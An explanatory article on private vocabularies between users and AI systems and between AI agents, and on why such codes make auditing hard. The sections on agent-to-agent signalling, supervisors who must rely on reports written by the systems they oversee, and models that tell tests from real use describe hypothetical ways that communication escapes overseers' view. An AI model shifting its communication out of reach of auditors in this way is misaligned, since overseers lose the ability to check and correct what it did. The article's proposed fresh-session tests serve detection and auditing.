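# Private vocabularies between people and AI systems, and why they are hard to audit

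## What is a private vocabulary between a person and a machine?

A private vocabulary is a set of words or signs that a person and a machine, or several machines, use with meanings outsiders don't know. People who work with AI systems build such vocabularies easily, sometimes without noticing, because a language model will act on a made-up command about as readily as on a dictionary word. The subject touches linguistics and philosophy, but its practical importance is in AI safety, because a private vocabulary may prevent someone who took no part in the conversation from finding out later what the person told the machine to do.

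A user might habitually give orders in eight invented words to an office assistant, a language model with access to a company's files and mail. One of the words is "velm", which the user takes to mean "archive this file". The user types "velm" with a contract open, and the contract moves from the shared folder to the archive. Months later, an auditor needs to know who removed the contract and on whose authority. The auditor is an outsider who must establish, from records or tests, what the user ordered and whether the assistant did it.

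The user, the assistant and the auditor each have different information. The user knows what they meant by "velm" but sees only the part of the result that appears on the screen. If the assistant also removes colleagues' access to every file it archives, the user may never find out. The assistant receives the word, the messages before it and any standing instructions from the company, so it can act on the user's intention only as far as the user has typed it. The auditor has a log with a time, the word "velm" and the name of a file that moved. Even if the log is complete and accurate, the auditor cannot tell from it what the user ordered.

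### Verifying a word and auditing an order

Verifying a word means checking whether its effect matches its glossary entry. The glossary is a written list of what each word in the vocabulary means. This follows engineering usage: *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, describes verification as "Assessing if the system works as specified". The specification for "velm" is one line long. To verify it, a tester opens some dummy files, types the word and looks where the files go. Without a glossary, the tester can still learn what the word does today, but has no written definition to check it against.

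Tests like this can mislead. For example, "velm" might archive files that the user owns but delete files that a colleague owns, and a tester who tries only the user's own files would miss the deletions. The number of trials needed depends on how many meanings are still possible. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. A clean run in a folder of dummy files is therefore weaker evidence about a model than a clean run would be about a vending machine, which cannot detect that it is being tested.

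Auditing concerns past events and requires more than a test. An auditor investigating the missing contract has to establish that the user typed "velm" in March, what the word meant then, whether the assistant did that and only that, and whether the user had the right to order it. A perfect test result in June doesn't directly establish any of this. The company may have replaced the model in April, or the user may have changed the glossary. Even if the word worked exactly as listed, the order could have been improper because the user had no right to archive that contract. A dated glossary from February, together with the March log and the company's rules on who may archive what, could settle most of the audit without a test.

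### Where the meaning of a word is stored

How hard the auditor's job is depends a good deal on where the meaning of "velm" sits, and here some machine-learning terms are unavoidable.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude models and notes that small tokens help a model handle words that weren't in its training data. A user can therefore use an invented word like "velm" without anyone adding it to a dictionary first. The context window is the text the model can refer to as it writes. If the user defined "velm" there in an ordinary sentence, an auditor with the full transcript can read the definition.

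Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called its weights, until its output is closer to what the developers want. In the first long stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data, often for a particular job. If the company fine-tuned its assistant on a thousand examples in which a file is archived after the word "velm", the word's meaning would be stored in the weights. An auditor who obtained those examples could probably infer the meaning, but an auditor with only the conversation logs would find no definition, because the user never needed to type one.

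In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a score called a reward, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. This can strengthen a signal just because it works, whether or not any person knows what it stands for. A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes while working on a task, before its answer. Bengio and colleagues credit these intermediate steps with large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. They are also an obvious place for an auditor to look for a remark like "velm, so archive the file", if the text is readable and the company kept it.

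### Four routes to a signal that outsiders cannot read

A private vocabulary forms most simply when the user defines a shorthand, for example by typing "from now on, when I write velm, archive the file I have open". The definition is written down and dated, so the auditor's main problem is finding it.

A convention that grows through use has no sentence that defines it. A convention here means a use of words that works because both partners expect it, though another use would have worked as well. For example, a user might mistype a file name as "velm" when asking an assistant to archive the file. The assistant archives the right file anyway, and the user, pleased, keeps typing "velm". After a few weeks the word works every time, though nobody ever said what it means. An auditor would need all or much of the history of the exchange to understand it, because any single entry looks like a typo.

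Learning agents can also develop a code by themselves. When researchers reward two programs for succeeding at a joint task and give them a channel for signals, the programs come to use signals whose meanings no person assigned. If the assistant and a second machine had settled on "velm" this way, even a willing user could not supply a glossary, because the user would not know what the word meant either.

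Finally, a signal may sound strange but be open to everyone. The well-known example is Gibberlink, which two developers, Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko, built in February 2025 at a London hackathon held by the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. In the video that made it famous, two voice agents discuss a hotel booking in English, establish that both are AI systems, and switch to chirps. ElevenLabs' promotional page *Gibberlink* calls this "AI's secret language".

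According to ElevenLabs' *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?*, the developers prompted one agent to book a room for a wedding and the other to act as the hotel's booking system. They instructed both to switch to sound signals if they believed the other side was an AI agent, but told neither that it was. Each agent's language model could call a tool, a piece of code that ended the voice call and continued the same conversation over ggwave, a free library that sends data as sound. In a question-and-answer text reproduced in *Gibberlink*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, Starkov says that neither the agents nor the developers invented the protocol, and that dial-up modems had used similar methods since the 1980s.

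Anyone can undo the encoding. Hackaday's *ggwave sings the songs of your data* (2022) explained it more than two years before the demonstration. The library splits the data into four-bit chunks and turns each chunk into one of sixteen tones, one for each value that four bits can take. It plays six chunks at once, each in its own frequency band so the receiver can tell them apart. In the audible version, the lowest tone is 1,875 Hz and each step up is 46.875 Hz. A chunk with the value five therefore sounds at 1,875 + 5 × 46.875, or about 2,109 Hz, in the lowest band, and sixteen steps higher, at about 2,859 Hz, in the next. The receiver detects a marker sound, identifies the frequencies present, converts them back into bits, and corrects small errors using extra data included by the sender.

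Nobody has to decode the sounds by hand. The page for the library's Python version, *ggwave*, provides a single command for decoding, and *Gibberlink* points readers to a free web page that displays the messages as text when they play the video at it. The agents' own screens also displayed parts of the conversation, including questions about dates and the number of guests. The library transmits 8 to 16 bytes a second, about the pace of ordinary speech. Starkov's stated reason for the switch was the computing cost of generating a human-sounding voice, not secrecy.

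### Why this is different from encryption

Encryption scrambles a readable message by a rule that depends on a secret key, and anyone who holds the key can recover the message. ROT13, a simple children's cipher with no key, moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so "velm" becomes "iryz". An auditor who finds "iryz" in the log and undoes the cipher recovers "velm" but learns nothing about the contract.

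A user's own shorthand comes closest to encryption, since its glossary works much like a spy's codebook. A convention that grew through use has no codebook to seize. Agents that learned a code never had a readable message to scramble, and messages sent with ggwave aren't secret. People do confuse private vocabularies with encryption, which is part of the joke in a satire of secret-AI-language stories by the newsletter writer Alberto. The satire ends with an "indecipherable" note, supposedly from an AI model, which a reader soon ran through the ROT13 cipher.

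More importantly for auditing, a log read with the wrong glossary can still make sense, whereas a wrong key to an ordinary cipher almost always produces garbage. A suspect who hands over a cipher key therefore cannot easily bluff. In the March log, however, "velm" could mean "archive this file" or "get this file out of the finance department's sight", if both orders would have sent the contract to the same folder. The auditor cannot tell from the readability of the result whether the glossary is the true one.

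### Private in fact, not in principle

In philosophy, "private language" has a stricter meaning. Ludwig Wittgenstein, in §243 of his *Philosophical Investigations*, imagined a language whose words refer to the speaker's immediate sensations, which only the speaker can know, so nobody else could understand it even in principle. He argued that such a language is impossible. His most famous case, in §258, is a diary in which someone writes "S" whenever a certain sensation returns. The diarist has no standard for using the sign beyond what seems correct at the time, and Wittgenstein concludes that talk of "correct" has no place there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, he did not mean personal codes, because others could in principle decipher them. Whether the argument works remains in dispute. Law (2025), in *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private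 Language Argument*, considers three interpretations and thinks that none succeeds. Garrett, in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, also rejects the diary argument, partly because of languages that are only contingently private. "Velm" is private in that contingent way, so the office case doesn't depend on whether Wittgenstein was right. Anyone with access can check whether a file has moved. The auditor's difficulty is that the evidence needed to establish the word's meaning is somewhere else or has been deleted.

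### How much there is to worry about

The strongest version of the worry assumes that a company logs every message and nobody tampers with the logs. A supervisor searches them for "delete" or "send outside the company" and finds nothing, because the user gave the orders as "velm" and seven other words. Only the user, whose conduct is in question, and the machine that carried out the orders can explain those words. The same problem could arise between two machines. ElevenLabs looks forward to automated systems that work together "in their own dedicated mode" and then send the human in charge "a simple text report". If the signals behind the report were not as open as ggwave's, that human would have to rely on a summary written by the systems they were supposed to supervise. This is an argument about what could happen, and Gibberlink is a poor example of it because its decoder is public.

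One reply to concerns about private vocabularies is that most shorthand is harmless and anyone can ask what it means. Staff in hospital wards and restaurant kitchens use abbreviations that baffle visitors, but a new colleague learns them in a week. Odd-looking machine text may be similar. In *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, Belshaw discusses the invented jargon that Anthropic found in the reasoning of its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in a few training environments. The models typically returned to a more normal register shortly before they responded to a person, and Belshaw is inclined to call the jargon "more compression than 'language'". This is one blogger's tentative impression, but it fits with the fact that people ordinarily shorten things to save effort.

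The reply is probably right about most words on most days, but the phrase "on request" looks weak. Nobody asks what "velm" means until the contract has gone missing. By then, the user may have left the company or may have a reason to give the innocent reading, and the assistant may be running on a different model from the one that handled the order. An explanation given in June describes how the word is understood in June. To establish what it meant in March, the auditor needs evidence that neither the user nor the machine could have adjusted afterwards.

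## Can a person teach a machine a vocabulary of their own?

A person can teach a machine a private vocabulary even if the two start with no language in common. In *Learning Language Games through Interaction*, Wang, Liang and Manning (2016) had 100 people try this in a computer game called SHRDLURN. A user can now define a new word such as "velm" for a language model in one sentence, but SHRDLURN is simple enough to follow at every step, and it shows how a word can work well even when the person and the machine attach different meanings to it.

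### A machine that starts without words

In the game SHRDLURN, the screen shows a row of stacks of coloured blocks. Only the player can see the target arrangement, and only the computer can move the blocks, so the player has to type instructions. These can be in any language, such as English, Polish or a made-up code. The computer responds with a ranked list of possible next arrangements. The player scrolls to the intended one and accepts it. The blocks then change, and the computer learns only from that choice.

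The computer starts with a small stock of actions. It can add a block of some colour to a set of stacks, or take the top block off each stack in a set. A set can be all the stacks, those with a given colour on top, the leftmost or rightmost of these, or everything outside some other set. The computer can therefore already take the top block off the leftmost stack with red on top, under the internal name remove(leftmost(with(red))), and the player supplies words for it. The player can't teach it a command that swaps two stacks in one go, because it has no such action.

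To rank the actions, the program uses a log-linear model. If x is what the player typed and z is a possible action, then

p(z | x) ∝ exp(θ · φ(x, z))

Here φ(x, z) is a long list of features, each pairing a piece of the typed phrase with a piece of the action, such as the word "red" with the operation leftmost. θ holds one weight for each feature. For each candidate action, the program adds up the weights of the features that are present, raises e to that total, and divides the result by the sum of the results for all candidate actions, so that the probabilities add up to one. Every weight starts at zero, so at first the program guesses at random. Suppose that after some play the total is 2 for one action and 0 for two others. Since e² is about 7.4, the favoured action gets 7.4 out of 9.4, or about 79%, and the others get about 11% each.

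When the player accepts an arrangement, the program changes θ by one small step in the direction that makes that arrangement more probable. But it receives only the picture the player accepted, and several actions can lead to the same picture. If the only red block is on the leftmost stack, "remove red" could mean removing the red block or removing whatever is on the left. The program therefore adds up the probabilities of all the actions that produce the accepted picture, and the step reduces −log of that sum, plus a penalty on large weights. Both readings become more probable, and they produce different pictures only on a later board where the red block is somewhere else.

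A learner like this makes a mistake that children tend to avoid. After it has learned "remove red", it responds to "remove cyan" by removing red blocks, because it already associates the word "remove" with that action. Wang and colleagues added a second layer that assumes the player is cooperative and picks the phrase that best suits the action. In their worked example, the basic model gives the red action 0.6 after "remove cyan" and the cyan action only 0.2. But "remove red" fits the red action better, with a score of 0.8. The second layer divides each action's score for "remove cyan" by its total for both phrases, which gives 0.43 for the red action and 0.67 for the cyan one. Rescaling across all the actions turns these into 0.24 and 0.38, so the model now prefers the cyan action to the red one, although the player never taught it "remove cyan".

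For the ten most successful players, this layer raised the share of phrases that the program interpreted correctly on the first attempt from 48.6% to 52.8%. Across all 100 players it made almost no difference (33.3% against 33.8%), because it assumes that players are consistent, and many weren't.

### What the players typed

The players were paid crowdworkers who got 50 increasingly difficult tasks and no example phrases. They typed 10,223 utterances in total. Most players used some form of English. Five invented a language, one typed in Polish, and one used Polish notation, a system from logic that puts the operation before the things it applies to.

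Wang and colleagues measured success by how far down the list a player had to scroll to find the right arrangement. One of the best players averaged 3.01 places with terse commands like "rem cy pos 1", and another averaged 2.78 with plain English like "remove the brown block". A player who typed "laugh with me" and "brown red red orange aqua orange" averaged 14.32. Another 22 players never taught the computer a language. They typed stray letters or "how are you" and finished the game mostly by scrolling, averaging 21.6 places per phrase against 7.4 for everyone else.

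The choice of language seems to have mattered less than consistency. Successful players used one word for each thing, built commands from short reusable parts, and worded their requests to roughly match the program's actions. Those who described the finished picture ("red orange red") or used row-and-column coordinates did badly. Three players left out the spaces, as in "orangeonorangerightmost", which the program treated as a single unknown word. Many players also adapted as they went. One typed "the" in each of the first 20 commands and in none of the last 75.

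These are correlations among people who chose their own style, but a comparison between versions of the program supports them. A version that memorised whole phrases got only 25.4% right for the top ten players, about half as many as the version that learned from parts. The office user invented an unrelated word for every action ("velm" and seven others), but Wang and colleagues found no player who did this. Each arbitrary word has to be taught separately, so eight are manageable but eighty would be a nuisance.

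Seven of the top ten players used numbers, although the program had no way to represent "the fourth stack." Wang and colleagues suggest that the program could interpret "pos" as rightmost and "pos 1" as leftmost, which works as long as the player refers only to the two end stacks. If an auditor had asked such a player for a glossary, the player would have written in good faith that "pos 4" means the fourth position. The log of accepted commands would have matched the glossary, even though the program was following a different rule.

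### New words from old ones

Picking from a list stops working once a machine can do more than a few things. A box of 3 × 3 × 4 cubes in ten colours allows about 10³⁶ arrangements, too many to scroll through. In a follow-up, *Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning*, Wang, Ginn and colleagues (2017) let people teach by definition instead. Their system, Voxelurn, is a world of coloured cubes that starts with a small core programming language. If the system can't interpret a phrase, or the user rejects every interpretation it offers, it asks the user to define the phrase in other words. Any unknown phrase in the definition must be defined in turn.

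One user's "add palm tree" goes down like this:

| Phrase | Definition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| add palm tree | brown trunk height 3; go to top of tree; add leaves here | builds the whole tree in three steps |
| brown trunk height 3 | add brown top 3 times | makes the trunk |
| add brown top 3 times | repeat 3 [add brown top] | core: stacks three brown cubes |
| go to top of tree | select very top of has color brown | core: selects the highest brown cube |
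| add leaves here | select all sides; add green | puts green cubes around the selection |
| select all sides | select left or right or front or back | core: selects the four neighbouring positions |

"Add green" is already a core command, so every branch of the definition now ends in core commands. An outsider can trace the steps by hand: the system stacks three brown cubes, selects the highest, then selects the four positions around it and fills them with green. But "go to top of tree" selects the highest brown cube, even if that cube isn't part of the tree. If a taller brown tower already stood nearby, the leaves would go on the tower, unless the system confined the command to the new tree. Voxelurn can do that, but when the user doesn't specify a scope, a learned model chooses one.

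Voxelurn generalises definitions into grammar rules so that users don't have to define every case separately. Suppose a user defines "add red top times 3" as "repeat 3 [add red top]". The system finds the parts of the new phrase that also appear in the definition and replaces them with slots. This produces the rule "add [colour] [direction] times [number]", so "add blue left times 5" works without its own definition. It can also produce a broader rule, "[action] times [number]", which repeats any action.

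A system can replace the wrong part of a definition when it turns the definition into a general rule. For example, a user might define "add red left and here" as "add red left; add red". If the system replaces the longest matching part, "add red left", with a slot for any action, the second cube will always be red. "Add blue left and here" would then put a blue cube on the left and a red one here. The correct rule has slots only for the colour and the direction. Voxelurn picks the replacement that its current model scores highest, and lowers the score of rules that give bad results. As Wang and colleagues point out, the same definition might therefore produce a different rule on another day. Even a glossary that records the definition word for word doesn't show what the system did with a variant of it.

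Seventy people qualified by copying a given structure, and 42 of them then built freely. In three days they built 230 structures and wrote 2,495 definitions, from which the system derived 2,817 rules. The core language had fewer than 100. By the end people had largely stopped using the core directly, and 85.9% of the last 10,000 accepted utterances used the language that the community had taught. Wang and colleagues offered prizes for structures and bonuses for definitions that others reused, so we can't infer from these motivated users what office workers would do unprompted.

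This vocabulary was public, since every definition became available to everyone. The system learned to rank interpretations partly by who wrote the rules behind them. It gave the lowest weight to a user who had defined many concepts as a single short word, the same kind of definition as "velm."

Users could not redefine the core. Wang and colleagues report that without this protection ambiguities "propagated uncontrollably", for example once "red" could mean many different colours. If somebody gave "top" a second meaning, the palm tree's trunk would change, and so would the tree and every garden that used it, though nobody had edited those entries. With a fixed core, a reader can trace any phrase back to terms whose meanings users cannot change.

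A language model has no base vocabulary with fixed meanings, so a user can redefine even the words used in earlier definitions. For example, a user can define "velm" as "archive this file" and add a week later that "archive" now means "delete".

### Where a language model keeps a definition

Defining a word in a conversation doesn't change the model itself. A mechanism called attention lets the model draw on any earlier text in its context window, so when "velm" appears again, the model can use the sentence that defined it. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) notes that this could allow recall of earlier wording without error, which people can't manage. The model loses the definition as soon as the defining sentence drops out of the context window, for example because the conversation has grown too long or the user has started a new one.

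Stored memory looks different to the user but works by the same mechanism as a glossary. The assistant's software saves a note, such as "velm = archive the open file", and inserts it into the text of later conversations, often without showing the user. If a transcript omits these notes, an auditor can see that "velm" works but not why. The auditor needs the notes as they stood at the time of the conversation.

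A word whose meaning is stored in a model's weights works in every new session of that model, for anyone who types it, but not in an unrelated model. Developers can also add a new word to a model and train only the numbers that represent it.

So far, this section has covered words that somebody defines or trains on purpose. For a shorthand to develop through use, the machine must also detect the names its partner has started using for things and use them consistently.

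### Shorthand that nobody defines

Researchers study this with reference games, in which one partner describes a picture and the other picks it out from several. The same pictures keep coming back, and two people usually end up with a word or two for each.

Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, tested five models that handle both text and images, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. Each game used four similar pictures, each of which came up six times. When the models described the pictures, none became more efficient on its own. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer messages as the game went on and kept changing their wording. The other two, IDEFICS and LLaVA, mostly repeated themselves.

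Hua and Artzi then tried increasingly explicit instructions. When they told GPT-4, Gemini and Claude to make every message shorter, the models complied but used new words where a person would have kept the old ones. The three behaved roughly like people only when the prompt also told them to reuse words from their earlier messages and to stop changing a message that couldn't get any shorter. That prompt more or less describes the desired result, and it applies only to this game.

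The models did much better at following someone else's shorthand. Hua and Artzi replayed messages from 54 recorded games between people, and by the last round GPT-4 and Claude picked the right picture every time, about as well as human listeners, who scored 99.54%. In this easier version, the pictures kept the same labels throughout, so a model could score well by learning that a phrase goes with label B, without looking at picture B. When the pictures changed places and labels at each turn, GPT-4 picked correctly 91.2% of the time in the last round.

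Training can produce the conventions that the prompts could not. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had copies of Google's Gemma 3 model play the game with each other. For each picture, they sampled four descriptions and trained the speaker to prefer the shortest one that the listener had understood. With human listeners, the trained model's messages about photographs became 41% shorter over a game, while success rose by about 15%. For tangrams, abstract figures made of simple shapes, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. The model needed both incentives. Rewarding success alone made messages 7% longer over a game, and rewarding brevity alone left a simulated listener doing little better than chance.

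A milder approach uses examples of people talking. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) used television scripts, in which characters describe something at length once and briefly afterwards, to train two small models to prefer the brief form for repeat mentions. In a word-guessing game that the models hadn't trained on, Gemma's messages went from 42.1 characters to 31.0 (a 26% cut), and Llama's from 48.4 to 41.6 (14%). Human players got down to 17.3 characters. That figure slightly overstates how well people did, because it excludes the 35.5% of participants whose wording stayed inconsistent, probably from misreading the instructions.

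### Pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs

Jones and colleagues tried a newer model, GPT-5, without special training. In their first experiment, 109 people played 50 turns with ten tangrams, swapping roles as they went. Each person played with either another person or GPT-5 and wasn't told which. Two copies of GPT-5 also played each other. Jones and colleagues measured shared wording by comparing each pair's successive descriptions of a figure and dividing the number of words in both by the number in either.

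| Pair | Correct picks, first round to last | Words per description | Shared wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | about 30 by the end | 0.23 to 0.30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | highest in every round |

The mixed pairs did worst. When people offered a short name for a figure, GPT-5 often didn't use it. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told the model to be brief and use comparisons such as "leaping dancer". Its messages became as short as a person's, but the mixed pairs still made more mistakes and shared fewer words than human pairs. With the same prompt, two copies of GPT-5 reached short, stable and accurate descriptions. Jones and colleagues suspect that partners need to see the figures in similar ways before they can agree on names. If they are right, an undefined shorthand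 forms more easily between two copies of a model than between a model and its user.

Other researchers dispute that the copies form conventions at all. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used pictures of baskets and found that pairs of AI agents kept using long descriptions while their accuracy fell from round to round. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026), which has authors from both teams, points out that partners swapped roles in the tangram game but kept them in the basket game.

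A separate group, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), devised a control that bears on this dispute. For *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, they collected tangram games from 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents and compared them with games from 42 human pairs. They then created artificial pairs by matching a round from one pair with a round from another that covered the same figure at about the same stage of the game. The speakers in an artificial pair both know the figure but have never talked to each other, so wording that depends on a shared past should disappear.

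Among people, the odds that a turn contained a shared expression were almost seven times higher in real pairs than in artificial ones. For GPT-5, the average share of such turns was nearly the same, at 97.9% in real pairs and 98.2% in artificial ones. The agents wrote about eight times as much per turn as people did, and at that length some overlap is almost inevitable. A person might just say "the batman", while an agent would write something like "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch".

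Overlap between two copies of a model is thus poor evidence of a convention. Jones and colleagues have a better argument, which is that their copies started at 56% and could hardly have reached 99% without learning something from the game. The agents in the later study had less chance to learn, because a session ended as soon as one of them gave away the answer's label, and each figure came up only 1.72 times on average, compared with 3.93 for people. Copies of GPT-5 probably use their history to become more accurate in some games, but accuracy within the pair doesn't show whether that history makes their descriptions harder for a stranger to understand.

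### The fresh-session test

To check whether an outsider could read the code, a tester can give the coded text, and nothing else, to a new session of the same model with memory switched off, then repeat the test with a model from another company. Somebody must write down the intended meaning beforehand, because a language model will usually offer a fluent interpretation of any string. It also helps to mix in decoys that look like the code but have no meaning.

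If both models recover the meaning, the text is probably abbreviated ordinary language, and an auditor can read it with the same tools. If only the original model does, the code depends on something in that model's training. Both models can also fail when there is a code, as they would with "velm", because its definition is in the old conversation. The tester should then restore that conversation in several separate copies and check whether "velm" has the same effect in each, and whether deleting the defining sentence removes the effect. If a supposed code still gives no consistent result with its whole history restored, there is little reason to think it is one.

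In something close to a fresh-session test, Hua and Artzi gave GPT-4 single messages from the recorded human games, with the pictures but without the history. It chose the correct picture 87.5% of the time for messages from the first round and 83.8% for the shortened ones from the last, where guessing would score 25%. Including the history raised its accuracy in the last round by about seven percentage points, to 91.2%, so most of the meaning of this shorthand was in the words themselves.

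The same test helps with two phenomena from ordinary use. In 2023, GPT-4 users shared prompts that told the model to compress a text as far as it could, using any abbreviations, symbols or emoji, into a form that only the model needed to understand. The result became known as Shogtongue, after the shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction that is an unofficial mascot for language models. Users intended to paste the compressed text into a new session and have the model expand it, so a fresh session is part of the method.

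A screenshot of a successful expansion doesn't show that GPT-4 has a language of its own. If the original was a well-known story, the model may be able to reproduce it from its training given only a title and three names. If the compressed text consists of clipped English words, another model could probably expand it too, which would make it shorthand, perhaps useful, but not specific to GPT-4. A convincing trial would use an unpublished text full of arbitrary details, such as an invented invoice with dates and sums, and count how many details the model recovers. It would also compare the result with a plain English summary of the same length, since an unreadable code has no advantage if it preserves no more than the summary does.

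The glyph exchanges that Adele Lopez documented in 2025 are harder to assess. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez went through hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, to learn what chatbots were doing with users who seemed to be losing touch with reality. Some exchanges are full of symbols that look like messages from one chatbot persona to another. Her search is good evidence that people and chatbots produce such texts, but it can't establish that a given string carries a message unless somebody recorded the message before the chatbot encoded it.

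Recurring symbols are weak evidence too. Two accounts may use the same glyphs because both rely on the same model, or because one user copied from the other. GPT-5 agents that had never interacted used the same wording almost all the time. Agreement between fresh sessions can also mislead, since both may interpret a spiral as growth or return because spirals usually suggest those things in human writing. A page of glyphs may well change a chatbot's tone without conveying any information, just as a page of verse might.

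Testing with an arbitrary message would avoid these problems. A tester could ask one chatbot to put "meet at 14:20 and bring the blue folder" into glyphs, then give the glyphs to a fresh session and to a different model. If the replies include the right time and colour, and still do when the tester repeats the test with other times and colours, the glyphs carry information. If the replies are about unity and light, the tester has no reason to think the glyphs contained an instruction.

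## Why do words that two partners share become hard for others to follow?

Two people who keep referring to the same things soon shorten what they call them, often dropping details that a stranger would need. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s using repeated reference games, a method researchers later applied to language models. In these games, one player, the director, describes shapes so that the other, the matcher, can pick them out. Over several rounds, researchers can watch a description turn into a name and then test whether anyone else understands it.

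### How a description shrinks

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, ran a classic version with eight pairs of Stanford students. The two players sat on either side of a screen, each with the same twelve tangrams on cards. One player, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to put the cards in a particular order, and they could talk as much as they liked. Each pair played six rounds, and the experimenters shuffled the cards between rounds. The six rounds took about 25 minutes, and players misplaced only 2% of the figures.

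In the first round, one director described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". In the second, the director asked for "the person ice skating that has two arms?", and in the third said much the same without the questioning tone. From the fourth round on, the director stopped mentioning the arms and called the figure "the ice skater". Across all eight pairs, the directors' average fell from 41 words per figure to 8, most steeply between the first and second rounds.

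Krauss and Weinheimer reported this shortening in 1964. In their best-known example, "the one that looks like an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" became "martini". Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs note that Krauss and Weinheimer's speakers tended to shorten only when the listener could talk back, so practice alone doesn't seem to explain it.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain the shortening as something the two partners do together. The director offers a description, and the pair moves on only when both believe that the matcher has understood. One director said "the rabbit", and the matcher answered with a hesitant "uh", so the director added that it was asleep, with ears and a head pointing down. Once the matcher accepted this, "the rabbit" could stand for the whole description. Matchers asked for more detail on 36% of the figures in the first round and 3% in the sixth.

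By the sixth round, the names no longer worked quite like ordinary descriptions. Within a round, each figure the pair places leaves fewer to confuse with the next, so the director should need fewer words towards the end. In the first round, directors used 4.6 fewer words with each successive figure, but in the sixth only 0.4 fewer. The drop was also smaller in proportion to the length of the descriptions. Judging by the averages, it was about three-quarters over the first round and two-fifths over the sixth. Directors were mostly repeating names that had worked before, whatever other figures were left.

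### Different pairs keep different words

Eight pairs are too few to show how much names vary from pair to pair. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, moved the game online with the same twelve tangrams and released more than 15,000 messages. Their main analysis covers 83 pairs who typed in a chat box. Each round had one target at a time, and each figure was the target six times. Directors again used fewer words each round. Three-quarters of the matchers sent at least one message in the first round, but only 4% did in the last. Directors also shortened a description more after a correct pick than after a mistake.

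Between the first round and the last, directors dropped 94% of their pronouns and 91% of words like "the" and "a", but only 59% of their nouns. They tended to drop whole phrases at once. They were most likely to keep words that they had originally used for just one of the twelve figures. The most distinctive word in a first description was still there in the last round roughly a quarter to a third of the time, compared with 2.5% to 6.6% for a word picked at random.

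This suits the matcher, who only needs to tell twelve familiar figures apart. An outsider who looks up the first description of a figure will find 57% of the words used in the last one. Some of the remaining words are closely related to words in the first description, such as "leg" where the director first wrote "foot". But one pair didn't start using its eventual name for a figure, "portrait", until the third round, so an auditor who had only the opening of that conversation would not see where the name came from.

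Hawkins and colleagues compared pairs by converting each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar meanings. Over the game, successive descriptions within a pair grew more alike, while descriptions from different pairs grew less alike. Many directors began by describing several features of a figure and later kept only one. "Person raising their arms up like a choir singer" became "choir singer", while other pairs settled on "ghost", "flying" or "angel". All of these descriptions worked, and an outsider can't tell from the figure alone which one a given pair chose.

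### What an overhearer misses

Schober and Clark (1989) tested whether someone who listens to the whole game can follow it as well as the matcher. A director told a matcher how to arrange twelve tangrams over several rounds, and overhearers tried to arrange them too from what they heard. Some overhearers listened from the start and others only from the third round. *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) reports that those who heard everything did better than the latecomers, but that both groups were less accurate than the matchers.

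Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, argue that partners in a conversation work on an utterance until both believe they understand it well enough for their purpose. In the reference game, the director moves on once the matcher says "okay". If the matcher sees a sleeping rabbit straight away, an overhearer who still sees a boot can't interrupt to ask for more detail. In the next round the director says only "the rabbit", and the overhearer still can't tell which figure is meant.

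An auditor who reads a complete log is in a similar position. The log contains the explanations the partner needed, and the auditor may need more. If an assistant gets an order right the first time, the user has no reason to explain it.

A reader who doesn't know the history can also draw the wrong conclusion from a name that seems clear. In a 1996 experiment by Brennan and Clark, people called a shoe "the shoe" while it was the only one in view. When other shoes appeared, they switched to "the pennyloafer", and many kept saying it after the other shoes had gone. Someone who arrived then might reasonably have assumed that there were other shoes to distinguish it from.

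Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, describe the final, shortest messages between partners as "often incomprehensible" to overhearers who missed the beginning. Boyce and colleagues found such messages easier to understand. They showed 60 people single exchanges from old games, without the rest of the conversation, and asked them to pick the figure being described from a set of twelve. People got 62% right, where guessing would give 8.3%. Exchanges from the last round were perhaps a little harder than those from the first, but difficulty depended more on which figure was being described than on the round.

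Software did worse than people but far better than chance. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, chose the right figure 31% of the time. Its score rose to 55% when Boyce and colleagues trained a small network to correct its choices, using other exchanges from the same collection of games.

They then selected ten games with especially strong private names and had 196 people each read all the exchanges from one game, either in the original order or shuffled. Reading in order multiplied the odds of a correct pick by 2.24, and having played in the original game multiplied them by a further 4.35. Someone who would get 60% right from shuffled exchanges would get about 77% right with the exchanges in order and 94% as an original player. Boyce and colleagues caution that the original players may have tried harder. Still, as in the overhearer experiment, the full record helped but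 didn't make up for not having taken part.

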